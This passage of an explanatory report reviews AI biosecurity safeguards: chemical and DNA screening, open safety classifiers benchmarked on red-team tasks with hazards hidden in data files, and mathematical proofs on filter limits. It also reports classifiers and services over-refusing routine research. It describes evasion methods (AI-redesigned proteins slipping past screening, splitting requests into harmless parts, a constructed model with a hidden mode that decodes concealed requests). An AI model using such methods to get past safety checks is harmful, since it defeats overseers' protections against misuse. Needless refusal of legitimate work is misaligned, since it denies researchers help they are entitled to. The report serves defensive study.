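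#### Testing both parts together

In the main test, the team paired 64 request templates with 82 compounds that came under US control after 2016 and with 410 comparison compounds. Half of the templates were questions about how to make or obtain the compound, and half were requests for facts or safety advice.

| Compound and request | Requests | Blocked | Held for review | Allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
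| Controlled compound, making or obtaining | 2,624 | 93.9% | 6.1% | 0% |
| Comparison compound, making or obtaining | 13,120 | 4.1% | 21.0% | 74.9% |
| Either kind, facts or safety | 15,744 | 0.3% | 1.4% | 98.3% |

The system allowed none of the requests to make or obtain a controlled compound, but it allowed nearly all requests for facts and safety advice. A word list could hardly do this, because the same compound names appear in both kinds of request. However, the system would also block or delay a quarter of the requests to make or obtain something from chemists doing ordinary work. Most of those were delays, because the system couldn't confirm a compound's identity or legal status, and better records would reduce them.

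The 93.9% doesn't measure how well the system detects unlisted substances, because the registry already included many of the later listings. The scores used only data from before the 2016 cutoff, but the registry contributed to the flags for 59 of the 82 compounds. Of the remaining 23, the scores flagged 18 and the system held the other five for review.

The number of requests also makes the test look larger than it is. The classifier never classified a request to make or obtain something as harmless in thousands of cases, but those cases came from only 32 templates, each repeated with 492 compounds. The templates were not a random sample of what people might type, since the team had examined the wording during development. Even with a random sample of 32, a perfect score would be compatible with a miss rate of up to about 9%. Misses matter because the system allows any request it classifies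 as descriptive or protective, whatever the molecule.

The team also tested a simpler method, which compares the meaning of a request with that of labelled examples, and the results give some idea of how much unfamiliar wording can matter. The method caught 44 of 53 restricted requests in one set but only 31 of 58 in a set with unfamiliar phrasing, where it also wrongly stopped 22 of 197 harmless requests. The fine-tuned classifier probably handles unfamiliar wording better, but we can't tell from the main test how much better.

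All 269 of its blocked or delayed requests for facts came from two templates, one about a purchase approval form and one about editing a text. Both contain words about making or obtaining chemicals, but neither is a request for help with doing so. A trained classifier can evidently still make the same mistake as a word list that flags "pancake recipe".

Shao and colleagues replayed the decisions with simulated tools and have not yet tried the system with a live laboratory.

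### Three general classifiers, one request reworded

The same paper tests whether off-the-shelf safety classifiers could do this job. The team chose Meta's Llama Guard, OpenAI's GPT-OSS Safeguard and Nvidia's Nemotron Content Safety. For each of 13 risky compounds and 13 harmless controls, it wrote 16 versions of a request, changing the form but not the compound or the task. Each classifier therefore judged 208 requests about each group.

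| Classifier | Risky compounds restricted | Control compounds restricted |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 26.0% | 34.1% |
| GPT-OSS Safeguard | 9.1% | 7.2% |
| Nemotron Content Safety | 1.0% | 1.0% |

Llama Guard had the highest recall, restricting 26.0% of requests about risky compounds, but it also restricted 34.1% of requests about harmless ones. A service that blocked 30% of messages at random would have done about as well. With 13 compounds in each group, the difference may be due to chance, but the test provides no evidence that Llama Guard can tell the groups apart.

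Llama Guard seems to have reacted to the form of the request. It restricted every request in both groups after one kind of rewriting in one format, and allowed only one of the 13 requests about control compounds after another kind. In a separate experiment, GPT-OSS Safeguard restricted all 72 requests about risky compounds and all 36 about reference compounds in one set of wordings.

The result suggests that a trained classifier, like a word list, can depend on surface features, especially on text unlike its training data. The test is somewhat unfair to classifiers, which usually judge whether a conversation is harmful, because the controls differed from the risky requests only in the compound. A classifier with little chemical knowledge cannot detect that difference, whereas a registry lookup finds it immediately.

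### Screening orders for DNA

Laboratories rarely make long pieces of DNA themselves. They send a sequence to a company, which makes the DNA and ships it, usually within days. Screening software first compares the order with known sequences from dangerous pathogens and toxins. According to *Beyond sequence similarity*, a 2026 review of these methods, the software usually searches a large database for the closest match and flags the order if that match is a sequence of concern. Otherwise, the company can go ahead.

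The comparison needs a list of sequences, but official control lists mostly name organisms and toxins. An industry group, the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, therefore began to compile the sequences, and in 2025 it set up a separate body to work on a shared list. Many genes in a dangerous bacterium do the same routine work as genes in its harmless relatives, so the software can flag an innocent order just because the sequence comes from the dangerous bacterium. It can also miss a hazardous sequence that resembles nothing on the list.

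*Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann, Alexanian et al., *Science*, 2025) measured the second kind of error. Researchers from Microsoft, DNA suppliers and makers of screening software used openly available AI software to produce altered versions of harmful proteins, then gave the corresponding DNA sequences to four screening tools. They tested roughly 76,000 variants of 72 proteins, according to Science News' *AI-designed proteins test biosecurity safeguards*.

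The tools flagged nearly all the proteins in their original form. On the variants, two tools did fairly well, one was mixed and one let most through, according to a news report quoted by the security expert Bruce Schneier (*The AI-Designed Bioweapon Arms Race*). eWeek's *‘Up to 100%’ of AI-Crafted Toxins Escape DNA Screens* reports that one tool initially flagged about 23% of the variants. The makers of three of the tools then updated their software, which brought average detection to 72%.

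Science News instead reports that the updated software missed only about 3% of variants. The two figures probably refer to different sets. Wittmann and colleagues claim the large improvement for the variants "more likely to retain wild type–like function", or to work as the natural protein does. A tool can do much better on those than on the whole collection. All four tools were also better at flagging variants whose structure was close to the original. The misses would then fall mostly on proteins that wouldn't work anyway. That is reassuring but unproven, because the team made none of the proteins and had to estimate by computer which would work.

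Microsoft's *The Paraphrase Project* compares altering a protein in this way to rewording a sentence without changing its meaning. Screening software uses similarity of sequence, the order of the building blocks, as a stand-in for similarity of function. This usually works because proteins with similar sequences tend to do similar things, but proteins with different sequences can also do the same thing.

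A DNA sequence filter is harder to get around than a word list, even though both compare the form of their input. Anyone can reword a question and still be understood, but altering a protein takes specialised software, and the result may well not work. The customer also can't be vague about the order, because the company makes exactly the sequence it receives.

The updated tools recognise more variants, but they still work by matching sequences against a list. A harmful protein unrelated to anything on the list would have no match, and better design software may produce variants that the tools miss. Horvitz suggests treating the tools like an operating system that needs regular security updates. A follow-up paper, *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* (Horvitz, 2026), tested four updated tools on variants divided into short pieces. Two detected them robustly without further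 changes, and upgrades improved the other two. The paper still calls for new methods that don't depend on sequence alone.

Publishing such a study could help people who intend harm, so the team restricted access to its data and methods. A nonprofit, the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science, reviews researchers' applications for access. Shao and colleagues also restricted access to ChemGuard-MS. Researchers can apply for its data and code, but the archive leaves out the models' raw answers and the reworded requests.

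Very few people seem to have tried to order a harmful protein. James Diggans of the DNA supplier Twist Bioscience told reporters the number was "close to zero". So nearly everyone whose order triggers an alarm is a legitimate customer, and the supplier has to find out who they are and why they want the sequence. *Beyond sequence similarity* treats this customer check as a separate safeguard that can't replace sequence screening.

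NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that a White House policy of 5 November 2026 requires laboratories with federal life-science funding to buy DNA only from suppliers that verify customers and screen orders with government-tested software. Suppliers must also keep records for at least eight years. The policy takes full effect in October 2027 and does not cover privately funded buyers, although suppliers may choose to screen everyone. Under these rules, a supplier can ask a customer about a flagged order and wait for an answer before shipping, whereas a chatbot normally has to respond within seconds to someone it knows little about.

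## Open safety classifiers tested on biology tasks

Several AI developers publish safety classifiers that anyone can download and use to screen requests to a chatbot. In August 2026 LatchBio, a San Francisco company that tests AI models on biology, tried six of them and found that they often behaved like word lists, although they had been trained on examples. The title of its blog post on the results, *Open Source Classifiers Do Not Stop AI Bioweapon Generation*, overstates what the test can show. Shao and colleagues saw a similar weakness when they tested Llama Guard on chemistry.

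### Hazards hidden in data files

LatchBio took its tasks from *BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark published a month earlier. Fourteen experts wrote its 107 tasks. The 61 routine tasks come from published research and often mention viruses, toxins or diseases. The other 46 are "red-team" tasks, invented to find failures in a safeguard. Each reads like ordinary laboratory work, but the attached data contain a hazard that only shows up on analysis. A check that reacts to alarming words will therefore tend to block the routine tasks and let the red-team tasks through.

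LatchBio tested the classifiers on 40 routine and 33 red-team tasks. The classifiers can't open files, so LatchBio pasted the data into the message. Each classifier judged every task three times, and the majority verdict counted.

Two of the six classifiers, Mistral's Shieldstral and OpenAI's GPT-OSS Safeguard, apply whatever written policy the user supplies. LatchBio gave both a policy on biological weapons that mentioned concealed hazards. Meta's Llama Guard 4, Nvidia's Nemotron, Alibaba's Qwen3Guard and WildGuard used their built-in categories.

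| Classifier | Red-team tasks caught (of 33) | Routine tasks blocked (of 40) | Right in total (of 73) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 | 25 (76%) | 22 (55%) | 43 |
| GPT-OSS Safeguard | 8 (24%) | 11 (28%) | 37 |
| Nemotron | 3 (9%) | 5 (12%) | 38 |
| Shieldstral, at its most accurate threshold | 0 | 0 | 40 |

A filter that never blocked anything would classify 40 tasks correctly, and of these four only Llama Guard 4 did better. But it blocked more than half of the routine tasks, which few biologists would accept. Its recall was 21 points higher than its false positive rate, but with so few tasks even that gap could be due to chance (95% interval about 0 to 42 points). GPT-OSS Safeguard and Nemotron blocked a slightly larger share of routine tasks than of red-team ones. Qwen3Guard blocked 14 routine tasks and WildGuard blocked 11.

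LatchBio also reports an overall score of about 28% for Nemotron, which doesn't fit its other figures. If Nemotron caught 9% of the red-team tasks and accepted 88% of the routine ones, it got 38 of 73 right, or 52%.

### Why no threshold rescued Shieldstral

Shieldstral gives each message a score between 0 and 1, and the user picks the threshold above which to block. To produce the score, the classifier reads a yes-or-no question about the message and computes one number for "yes" and one for "no":

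score = e^yes ÷ (e^yes + e^no)

Equal numbers give a score of 0.5, the threshold Mistral uses in its own tests. Mistral's *Introducing Shieldstral* (2026) presents the continuous score as an advantage because users can set their own threshold or rank messages by score. These options only help if hazardous messages tend to score higher than harmless ones.

Suppose a classifier scores two hazardous tasks 0.1 and 0.3, and two harmless tasks 0.2 and 0.4. A threshold of 0.35 blocks only one harmless task. Lowering it to 0.25 also blocks a hazardous task, 0.15 adds the other harmless one, and 0.05 blocks all four. At every setting, the filter blocks at least as many harmless tasks as hazardous ones, because moving the threshold doesn't change the order of the scores.

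AUC, short for "area under the curve", measures how well a classifier's scores rank hazardous items above harmless ones. The curve plots recall against the false positive rate at every possible threshold. The area under it equals the probability that a randomly chosen hazardous item scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, counting a tie as half. A perfect ranking has an AUC of 1 and a random one 0.5. In the example, the hazardous task scores higher in only one of the four hazardous-harmless pairs (0.3 against 0.2), so the AUC is 0.25.

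Shieldstral's AUC was 0.41, meaning that it scored the red-team task higher than the routine one in about 540 of the 1,320 possible pairs (33 red-team tasks × 40 routine tasks). LatchBio checked every threshold, and none classified more than 40 of the 73 tasks correctly, the number Shieldstral gets right by accepting everything. The AUC alone would not have established this, because part of the curve can be above chance even when the AUC is below 0.5. The most aggressive setting in the results blocked 24% of the red-team tasks and more than half of the routine ones.

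The score was no help on these tasks, but the test doesn't establish that it is reliably backwards, so it doesn't justify blocking low-scoring tasks instead. With this few tasks, the 95% interval for the AUC runs from about 0.28 to 0.54, which includes 0.5, the value expected by chance.

LatchBio puts more emphasis on Shieldstral's average scores, which were 0.072 for routine tasks and 0.005 for red-team tasks. A few high scores on routine tasks could produce that gap. The 33 red-team scores add up to only about 0.17, so none can have reached Mistral's usual threshold of 0.5, and Shieldstral would have caught none of those tasks at that setting.

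Mistral's own tests gave very different results. In the technical report *Shieldstral* (Calvi, Sooriyarachchi and colleagues, 2026), the classifier has an F1 of 0.936 on text about weapons of mass destruction, and GPT-OSS Safeguard has 0.966. A language model wrote those test items in pairs, one about the category in question and one about a neighbouring category, such as conventional weapons. Both classifiers can evidently recognise text that is openly about weapons of mass destruction. But these scores are a poor guide to performance on a red-team task, where the wording isn't about weapons and a classifier would have to work out what a long string of letters does.

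### Disease names and unrelated reasons

The routine tasks blocked most often all named a well-known disease or hazard. Five of the six classifiers blocked each of four tasks, which involved Salmonella, malaria, multiple sclerosis and meningitis, and four blocked a diagnostic test for Ebola. All of these tasks were defensive or basic research. LatchBio suspects that the classifiers learned to associate the names with outbreaks and infection from their training text.

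The classifiers often flagged tasks under categories that clearly didn't fit. Qwen3Guard labeled malaria-control work on mosquitoes "Sexual Content" and an analysis of how flu strains are related "Jailbreak". Llama Guard 4 labeled the Ebola test "Code Interpreter Abuse", a category that Meta's *Llama Guard 4 12B* illustrates with attacks on computer systems.

Llama Guard 4 has a category for biological and other indiscriminate weapons. It flagged this category 34 times on routine tasks, including vaccine work, and three times on red-team tasks. (These must be counts of single runs, since the classifier blocked only 22 routine tasks.) It flagged the red-team tasks it caught mainly as code abuse, so its 76% recall overstates how well it detects biological hazards. It was probably reacting to scripts and data, which are also common in harmless biology work.

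GPT-OSS Safeguard writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict. The reasoning was on topic and mentioned dual use in most runs. On the red-team tasks, however, it concluded that the work was benign in 84% of runs, often without analysing the data. On the malaria task, it identified the defensive purpose but concluded that the policy still required a block.

LatchBio found that on red-team tasks, correct verdicts came with longer reasoning than mistakes (a median of 343 words against 141), while on routine tasks the mistakes came with longer reasoning (321 against 202). The company explains each result separately, but a simpler reading is that verdicts to block came with longer reasoning in both cases, though blocking was correct on red-team tasks and wrong on routine ones.

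The pattern is consistent with names being the trigger, but LatchBio did not rerun the same tasks with the names removed, which would have nearly settled the question. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) offers some support from outside biology. It reports a test on harmless prompts containing one, two or three phrases typical of attempts to hijack a model. Qwen3Guard wrongly flagged none of the prompts with one phrase and 3.5% of those with three, while WildGuard's rate rose from 0.9% to 2.7%. The effect is slight, because these increases amount to four prompts and two prompts respectively, and two other classifiers flagged nothing.

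*HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), which describes another open classifier, explains how a trained filter could come to rely on sensitive words. If most training examples that contain such a word are labeled "unsafe", the word alone predicts the label, and a classifier can do well in training without learning anything about intent. The remedy is to pair harmful examples with harmless ones that share their topic and vocabulary, such as historical or clinical questions, so that the word no longer predicts the label. This should reduce false alarms over disease names, but it would do little to catch a hazard concealed in a data file that contains no such words.

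### A hard test for a small classifier

Some of these failures reflect a poor match between tool and task more than a weakness of trained classifiers in general. Developers trained these six classifiers to spot many kinds of harm in conversation, from hate speech to fraud, and LatchBio acknowledges that only Llama Guard 4's categories explicitly mention biological weapons. Mistral's *Shieldstral 1.0 3B* warns that very long documents can make the classifier less reliable. WildGuard sometimes failed to give a verdict on pasted sequence data, instead repeating one phrase or producing strings of made-up DNA letters. A service that expects sequence files would do better to screen them with the kind of software that DNA suppliers use.

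The test also covers only one layer, the check on what the user sends. Meta designed Llama Guard 4 to work inside a larger system, and its published figures (69% recall and 11% false positives on English text) come from checking a model's answers. Large developers also use classifiers trained specifically on biology, and these results are not direct evidence of how well those classifiers work.

### Commercial services on the same benchmark

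Wintermute and colleagues had already tested whole services on all 107 tasks. They ran ten models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, most of them in two different harnesses (the software that lets a model open files and run programs). Each of the 16 resulting configurations attempted every task three times.

Refusal rates ranged from 7% to 74% on routine tasks and from 1% to 62% on red-team tasks, which concealed hazards. Nearly every configuration refused routine tasks more often than red-team tasks. Anthropic's Opus models had the highest refusal rates on both. In most configurations, the provider's outer filter produced most of the refusals, before the model had reasoned about the task. For example, OpenAI's filter blocked 40% of the routine tasks given to GPT-5.5, and the model itself refused another 4%.

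Wintermute and colleagues conclude that the filters respond to surface wording, citing a correlation of 0.91 between the two refusal rates across 16 configurations. This is weak evidence, because services that differed only in overall strictness would show the same correlation whatever their filters responded to. Half of the configurations also ran Anthropic models, so the 16 cases are not independent. The higher refusal rate on routine tasks is better evidence, since a filter that responded to the biology itself should refuse those tasks less often.

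That result partly reflects how the experts wrote the tasks. They put the risk in the data and kept obvious warning words out of the red-team requests, while the routine tasks are full of them. The benchmark exposes filters that work like word lists well, but it can't be used to estimate how many hazardous requests a service misses in ordinary use, where a novice may well ask openly. Refusing a routine task also isn't always a mistake. Wintermute and colleagues say these tasks aren't "perfectly safe", and a company may choose to block dual-use work from people it hasn't vetted.

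BioSecBench-Refusal gives models long tasks with files and tools, so its refusal rates may not apply to direct questions. *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) introduces a separate benchmark for such questions. Its 542 prompts include 144 that a model should never refuse, such as general questions about risky topics.

Wintermute and colleagues also asked the models to judge whether each task was acceptable rather than do it. GPT-5.5 and xAI's Grok then correctly refused between 14.5% and 19.6% of the red-team tasks, up from 13%. The researchers take this as a sign that reasoning helps, and call the estimate preliminary. But GPT-5.5's refusals of routine tasks also rose, from 4% to 20%, so the instruction may simply have made it more cautious.

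A later result is better evidence that reasoning helps. On 1 September 2026 LatchBio reported that Grok 4.6 was the first system to score above 50% on both halves of the benchmark. According to xAI's *Biosecurity at the frontier* (2026), it refused 59.2% of the red-team tasks and completed 64.8% of the routine ones. Nearly all the refusals came from the model itself, which opened the files and compared their contents with the stated purpose. These trained refusals caught concealed hazards that an outer filter reading only the request could not, but missed about four in ten.

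LatchBio has a commercial interest in these results. It sells benchmarks, audits and red-teaming to AI developers, as advertised in *Latch Biosecurity*, and developers have more reason to buy them if existing safeguards look weak. Access to the full set of tasks is restricted, which is sensible for material of this kind but makes it difficult for outsiders to check the scores.

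## Mathematical proofs about what filters cannot do

The classifiers LatchBio tested were small and general, so a better one might have caught more. Several mathematical results apply to whole classes of filters, including ones nobody has built. Some come from computability theory, the study of what programs cannot do even with unlimited time. Others come from cryptography, which relies on problems that take too long to solve in practice. All of them depend on assumptions that matter a great deal for hazardous biology.

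### Judging a text by what it does

In *LLM Censorship* (2023), Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues distinguish two kinds of rule. A syntactic rule, such as a ban on certain words, concerns the characters in a text, and a program can check it perfectly. A semantic rule, such as a ban on instructions for an illegal act, concerns the text's meaning. They argue that semantic rules can be undecidable, meaning that no program can judge every possible text correctly.

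Their argument is about texts that describe programs, since language models write code as well as prose. Suppose the bakery wants a checker that reads any program and reports whether it would ever print the secret cake recipe. Running the program and waiting isn't enough, because a program that has printed nothing after a week might still print the recipe on the eighth day. Take any program, silence its output and add a last line that prints the recipe. The new program prints the recipe if and only if the original finishes. A perfect checker could therefore determine whether any program finishes, which Alan Turing showed was impossible in the 1930s. Rice's theorem, from 1953, extends this result to any question about a program's behaviour that has the answer "yes" for some programs and "no" for others.

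Glukhov and colleagues accept that Rice's theorem "does not technically apply", because real computers have limited memory and services limit message length. They point out that judging what a program will do is still hard in practice, a problem that makers of antivirus software face.

Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026) prove in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* that, if a model could output any finite string, a filter can block every forbidden output and allow every permitted one if and only if the rule defining what is forbidden is decidable. If the rule is undecidable, any filter that blocks everything forbidden also blocks infinitely many harmless outputs. A ban on listed phrases is decidable, so a word list can enforce it without error. But the bakery's owner wants to protect the recipe, and a perfectly enforced ban on "cake" and "recipe" still lets the honey sponge question through.

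The theorem's "infinitely many" is a count of strings, regardless of how often they come up, so the result is less serious than it sounds. Suppose a very long but finite list of outputs accounts for 99.9% of what a model produces in ordinary use. A filter that allows only the harmless outputs on the list never lets a forbidden output through, and it blocks a harmless one less than 0.1% of the time. Nobody could write that list, but Amer and colleagues use this argument to show that undecidability puts no lower limit on a filter's average error. Limiting the length of outputs also removes the obstacle in principle, because the finite number of possible outputs would fit in an enormous lookup table.

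The result is even less relevant to biology, where most hazardous answers would be explanations for a person to follow. Amer and colleagues have a theorem about messages that lead a reader to cause harm, but it assumes the reader can carry out any program exactly, with unlimited time and memory, which no biologist can do. The difficulty in biology is more often deciding which help is too dangerous to give, and a person would still have to write that rule even if a computer could apply any rule perfectly.

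The same paper has a more encouraging result for models that control laboratory equipment. If a monitor sees every action before it happens and can stop it, it can perfectly enforce a ban on a fixed set of actions, even though no program can always predict from the code which actions will follow. This is a good reason to check what a machine is about to do instead of judging the text of its plan, provided that somebody can specify the forbidden actions. The result doesn't help with a chatbot, because there the harmful action is delivering the text.

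Another result from Glukhov and colleagues does cover messages of limited length. A rewritten text carries the same content as the original if the reader can reverse the rewriting, so a ban on that content should cover both. Suppose the model can apply any reversible rewriting, and the filter checks only the output, with no information about which rewritings the reader can reverse. Any output could then be a rewriting of any other, so the filter has to allow everything or block everything.

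The result depends on a very strict standard, which forbids even an ordinary weather forecast because it might mean something else to some reader. A service can reasonably block only what most readers could use. As Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge, the result also doesn't cover filters that check the user's messages together with the answer. Some companies now use classifiers that do this.

### Harmless parts, harmful whole

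Splitting a harmful text into parts would defeat even a filter that judged every individual text correctly. Glukhov and colleagues describe a complex text as a set of parts and a structure that joins them. A user who knows the structure can ask for the parts in separate conversations and assemble them outside the service, where no filter operates.

Suppose a filter gives each answer x a harm score h(x) and allows the answer if the score is at most t. After n allowed answers, and assuming that harm simply adds up, the filter guarantees only that

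h(x₁) + h(x₂) + … + h(xₙ) ≤ n × t

The right-hand side grows with every answer, so checking each answer separately puts no fixed limit on the total. If the whole cake recipe scores 1 and the threshold is 0.3, four answers that score 0.25 each will pass and together reveal the whole recipe. Lowering the threshold to 0.1 raises the number of questions needed from four to ten, but also blocks more innocent customers. The total harm can also exceed the sum of the scores, because two facts that are useless separately may be valuable together.

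Someone who asks a model for a forbidden text letter by letter must already know the text, so the argument becomes absurd at its extreme, even though no service can block the alphabet. Glukhov and colleagues concede that their user has to know the structure and which harmless questions will produce the parts, and that the danger needs judging case by case. The need for this kind of knowledge is a real obstacle for the novices OpenAI worries about, who lack it. They could also ask the model for the structure, but a filter is more likely to recognise that request than a question about one small part.

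*Breach By A Thousand Leaks* (Glukhov, Han and colleagues, 2024) concludes that a defence has to limit the total information that leaks across many answers, and proves that any such limit makes the model less useful.

A service can limit the total information a user obtains only by tracking that user across conversations, as account review can. A model trained to refuse usually can't do this, because it sees only the current conversation. The composition argument therefore applies at least as strongly to refusals as to filters, although Glukhov and colleagues made it about filters.

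### A filter weaker than its model

A service runs its filters on huge numbers of messages, so it usually gives them much less computation than the main model. In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) asked whether this difference alone makes perfect filtering impossible.

The proof assumes that time-lock puzzles exist. Such a puzzle is quick to make but takes a set number of steps to solve, and sharing the work among many computers doesn't make it faster. In 1996, Ronald Rivest and colleagues proposed one based on repeatedly squaring a number, where each step needs the previous result. Nobody has proved that there is no shortcut, but cryptography commonly relies on such assumptions.

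Given these puzzles, Ball and colleagues prove that for any sufficiently varied source of innocent prompts, there exist a language model and a source of adversarial prompts with two properties. The adversarial prompts make the model produce harmful output, and no filter that runs much faster than the model can tell them from the innocent ones. Roughly, this is because working out what a prompt means can take more computation than the filter has. The theorem requires the filter to let innocent prompts through, since it could otherwise succeed by blocking everything.

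The theorem proves only that vulnerable models exist. Ball and colleagues construct one specially, with a hidden mode in which it recovers a concealed request and obeys it. Marinov and Fitzgerald (2026), in *Lecture 18*, their notes on an MIT lecture by co-author Greg Gluch, explain that the theorem does not imply that every deployed model is vulnerable. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026), which restates the team's theorem about outputs as a game between attacker and defender, calls the constructed model malicious.

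Ball and colleagues rule out a fast filter that works for every model. Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025) overstated this result when it reported that the results should "always hold for any filter-based alignment system". The result is a serious problem for a regulator or customer who has to filter someone else's model without inspecting it. A company that filters its own model is in a better position because it trained the model and can examine it.

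#### How much weaker?

If the model takes t steps, the theorem covers filters limited to fewer than about t^ε steps, where ε is some constant between 0 and 1. If ε is 0.5 and the model takes 10¹² steps, the theorem covers filters limited to about 10⁶ steps, a millionth as many. It would not cover a filter allowed 10¹⁰ steps, a hundredth as many as the model. These numbers are only an illustration, since the theorem describes what happens as t grows and doesn't fix ε.

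Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2026) defend the assumption in *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment*, the published version of the paper, by pointing out that Llama Guard 4 has about 12 billion parameters, far fewer than a model like GPT-5. Parameter count is a loose guide at best, because time-lock puzzles restrict how many sequential steps a filter can take, which is different from how many parameters it has.

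A company could also use a filter as capable as the model. Marinov and Fitzgerald confirm that the theorem does not rule this out. Ball and colleagues object that anyone with such a filter could use it in place of the untrusted model, and that somebody would still have to make the filter safe. The objection is weaker for a company that already trusts its model fairly well and wants a second check. Running another copy of the model as the filter would roughly double the cost, though a jailbreak that works on one copy may well work on the other.

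OpenAI's two-stage check wouldn't help in the theorem's worst case, because the fast classifier couldn't distinguish the adversarial prompt from a harmless one and might not pass it to the stronger model.

#### Checking the answer instead

Ball and colleagues prove a separate theorem for output filters, which have more information to work with. For any model, they construct another model and a measure of harm such that no efficient filter can tell the new model's harmful outputs from harmless ones, even if the filter runs for longer than the model. Unlike the earlier argument about reversible rewriting, this theorem doesn't require the reader to share a secret with the model, because anyone who uses enough computation can recover the harmful content.

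The proof depends mostly on its measure of harm. Ball and colleagues design this measure for the proof, and computing it can take far longer than the filter is allowed to run. They accept that output filters are "trivial to construct" where harm is easy to recognise.

An output filter reads the same text as the user, and a novice needs that text to give clear instructions. A classifier with enough knowledge of biology should therefore recognise many hazardous answers, though not the parts of a task that has been split up. The theorem applies better to answers that contain DNA or protein sequences, because a sequence's harmful function can be hard to infer from its letters, as Wittmann and colleagues found when redesigned proteins got past screening software.

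### Average errors and determined attackers

No company needs a perfect filter. It needs one that makes few mistakes and makes attacks expensive. A low average error rate doesn't guarantee the second, because attackers choose their prompts carefully and ordinary users don't. Amer and colleagues express this with a simple bound:

expected loss per use ≥ α × σ × λ

Here α is the probability that an attacker is behind a given use of the model, σ is the probability that the attacker gets a forbidden output past the filter, and λ is the least harm such an output would do. Suppose one use in a million comes from an attacker who succeeds 20% of the time and does at least $50 million of damage with each success (the figures are invented). The expected loss is then at least $10 per use, however accurate the filter is on ordinary traffic. Halving the attacker's success rate would halve this bound.

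Amer and colleagues therefore recommend replacing a rule such as "never output X" with a tolerated error rate for a stated attacker and kind of use. The advice is sensible for any semantic rule, decidable or not. It also means a company should test its filter against people trying to get past it, since a test on typical messages can't measure σ.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) similarly aims to reach a point where the "cost of finding new exploits exceeds attackers' resources". In a June 2026 announcement, NIST recommends constant red-teaming, frequent updates and plans for quick recovery. It bases this advice on a proof by one of its scientists, Vassilev (2025), in *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every adversarial prompt. Vassilev counts training a model to behave well as a guardrail, so the claim also covers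 trained refusals.

The proof does not establish this. It adapts a version of Gödel's incompleteness theorem about the shortest program that can output a given string. Some forbidden prompts have no short program that outputs them, and Vassilev argues that a checker can't always prove this. But a filter can block a prompt without knowing anything about its shortest program. A filter that blocks everything is also a simple counterexample, since it withstands every adversarial prompt. A correct theorem would have to require the filter to let harmless prompts through, as the theorems by Ball's team and Amer's team do. Past experience with jailbreaks is still reason enough to follow NIST's practical advice.

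### Whether judgement has to sit inside the model

Ball and colleagues concluded in 2025 that "an aligned AI system's intelligence cannot be separated from its judgment". The published version of their paper omits this line from its title and abstract, and concludes instead that filtering requires access to the model's internals and about as much computation as the model uses.

Trained refusals have an advantage over filters, because a model that has decoded a concealed request can, in principle, refuse it, while a weaker filter never decodes it. But the proof does not guarantee that the model will refuse, and the model in the proof decodes the request and answers it. Ball and colleagues also report that a later attack, inspired by their theorem, got past safeguards trained into several commercial models, which recovered the concealed requests and answered them.

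Impossibility results also exist for trained refusals. Glukhov's 2023 paper cites a proof by Wolf and colleagues that, under strong assumptions about how the model works, if a model has any chance of producing bad output, some prompt can make that output as likely as an attacker wants. Dutt (2026), in *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering*, studied training that makes harmful outputs less likely but not impossible, combined with filters that have limited computation. Giving the filter more computation lowered the rate of harmful output in Dutt's experiments, but the rate levelled off above zero. The combinations tested therefore could not eliminate harmful output, though a low enough rate could be acceptable for a service.

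A classifier can read the model's internals while the service's code makes the decision, as with OpenAI's activation classifiers. Such a classifier can use the model's interpretation of a request even if it is much smaller than the model. Neither set of proofs rules out this approach, because the filters in Ball's theorems have no access to the internals and Glukhov and colleagues left such methods out of their 2023 analysis. Glukhov and colleagues did doubt that anyone could guarantee that these methods would be reliable.

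## Trained refusals compared across 52 models

The proofs don't establish how often real models refuse hazardous requests, which depends on how developers train them. After pretraining alone, a model has not learned to refuse, so it continues a question about a dangerous pathogen as readily as one about baking a cake. Developers train it to refuse in later stages.

### Rewarding the right refusals

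OpenAI's *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes the three-step method that the company also used for ChatGPT. In the first step, people write good answers to sample prompts, and the developer trains the model to imitate those answers. A developer can teach refusal by pairing hazardous requests with polite refusals, and harmless requests on the same subject with full answers.

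People then compare different answers to the same prompt, and a second model, the reward model, learns from their choices to score answers. The survey *Large Language Model Instruction Following* (2023) notes that the reward model is usually smaller than the main model. The reward model should score a refusal higher than an answer if the request is hazardous, and lower if the request is harmless.

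The last step is reinforcement learning. The main model writes many answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring answers more likely. The developer tries to maximise

E[r(x, y)] − β × KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here r(x, y) is the reward for answer y to prompt x, and E[…] is its average over many prompts and answers. π is the model in training, and π₀ is the model after the first step. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the model's probabilities have drifted from their starting values, and β sets how heavily that drift counts against the reward. *Aligning Language Models with Offline Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) explains that this penalty limits over-optimisation of the reward model. A reward model only approximates human judgement, so without the penalty the main model could drift towards strange, unwanted answers that score well.

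The penalty also means that training makes a hazardous answer unlikely rather than impossible. The objective has an exact solution, in which the new probability of each answer is proportional to

π₀(y | x) × e^(r(x, y) ÷ β)

In an invented example, the starting model refuses a certain hazardous request 10% of the time, a refusal earns one point more than an answer, and β is 0.2. The odds of a refusal start at 1 to 9 and are multiplied by e⁵, or about 148, which brings them to roughly 16 to 1. The trained model then refuses 94% of the time and answers the other 6%. A larger reward or a weaker penalty shrinks the 6%, but never to zero. Real training only approximates this solution, so the formula can't predict a particular model's refusal rate, but it explains why Dutt's experiments with this kind of training left some harmful output.

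The same training process can produce over-refusal, which means declining a legitimate request. If the reward model gives high scores to refusals whenever a request mentions a pathogen, training will make the main model refuse vaccine questions too.

### Teaching the policy itself

A model trained on examples has to infer the rule behind them. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) attributes some harmful answers and some over-refusal to this, and to many models answering immediately, without time to reason about a difficult case.

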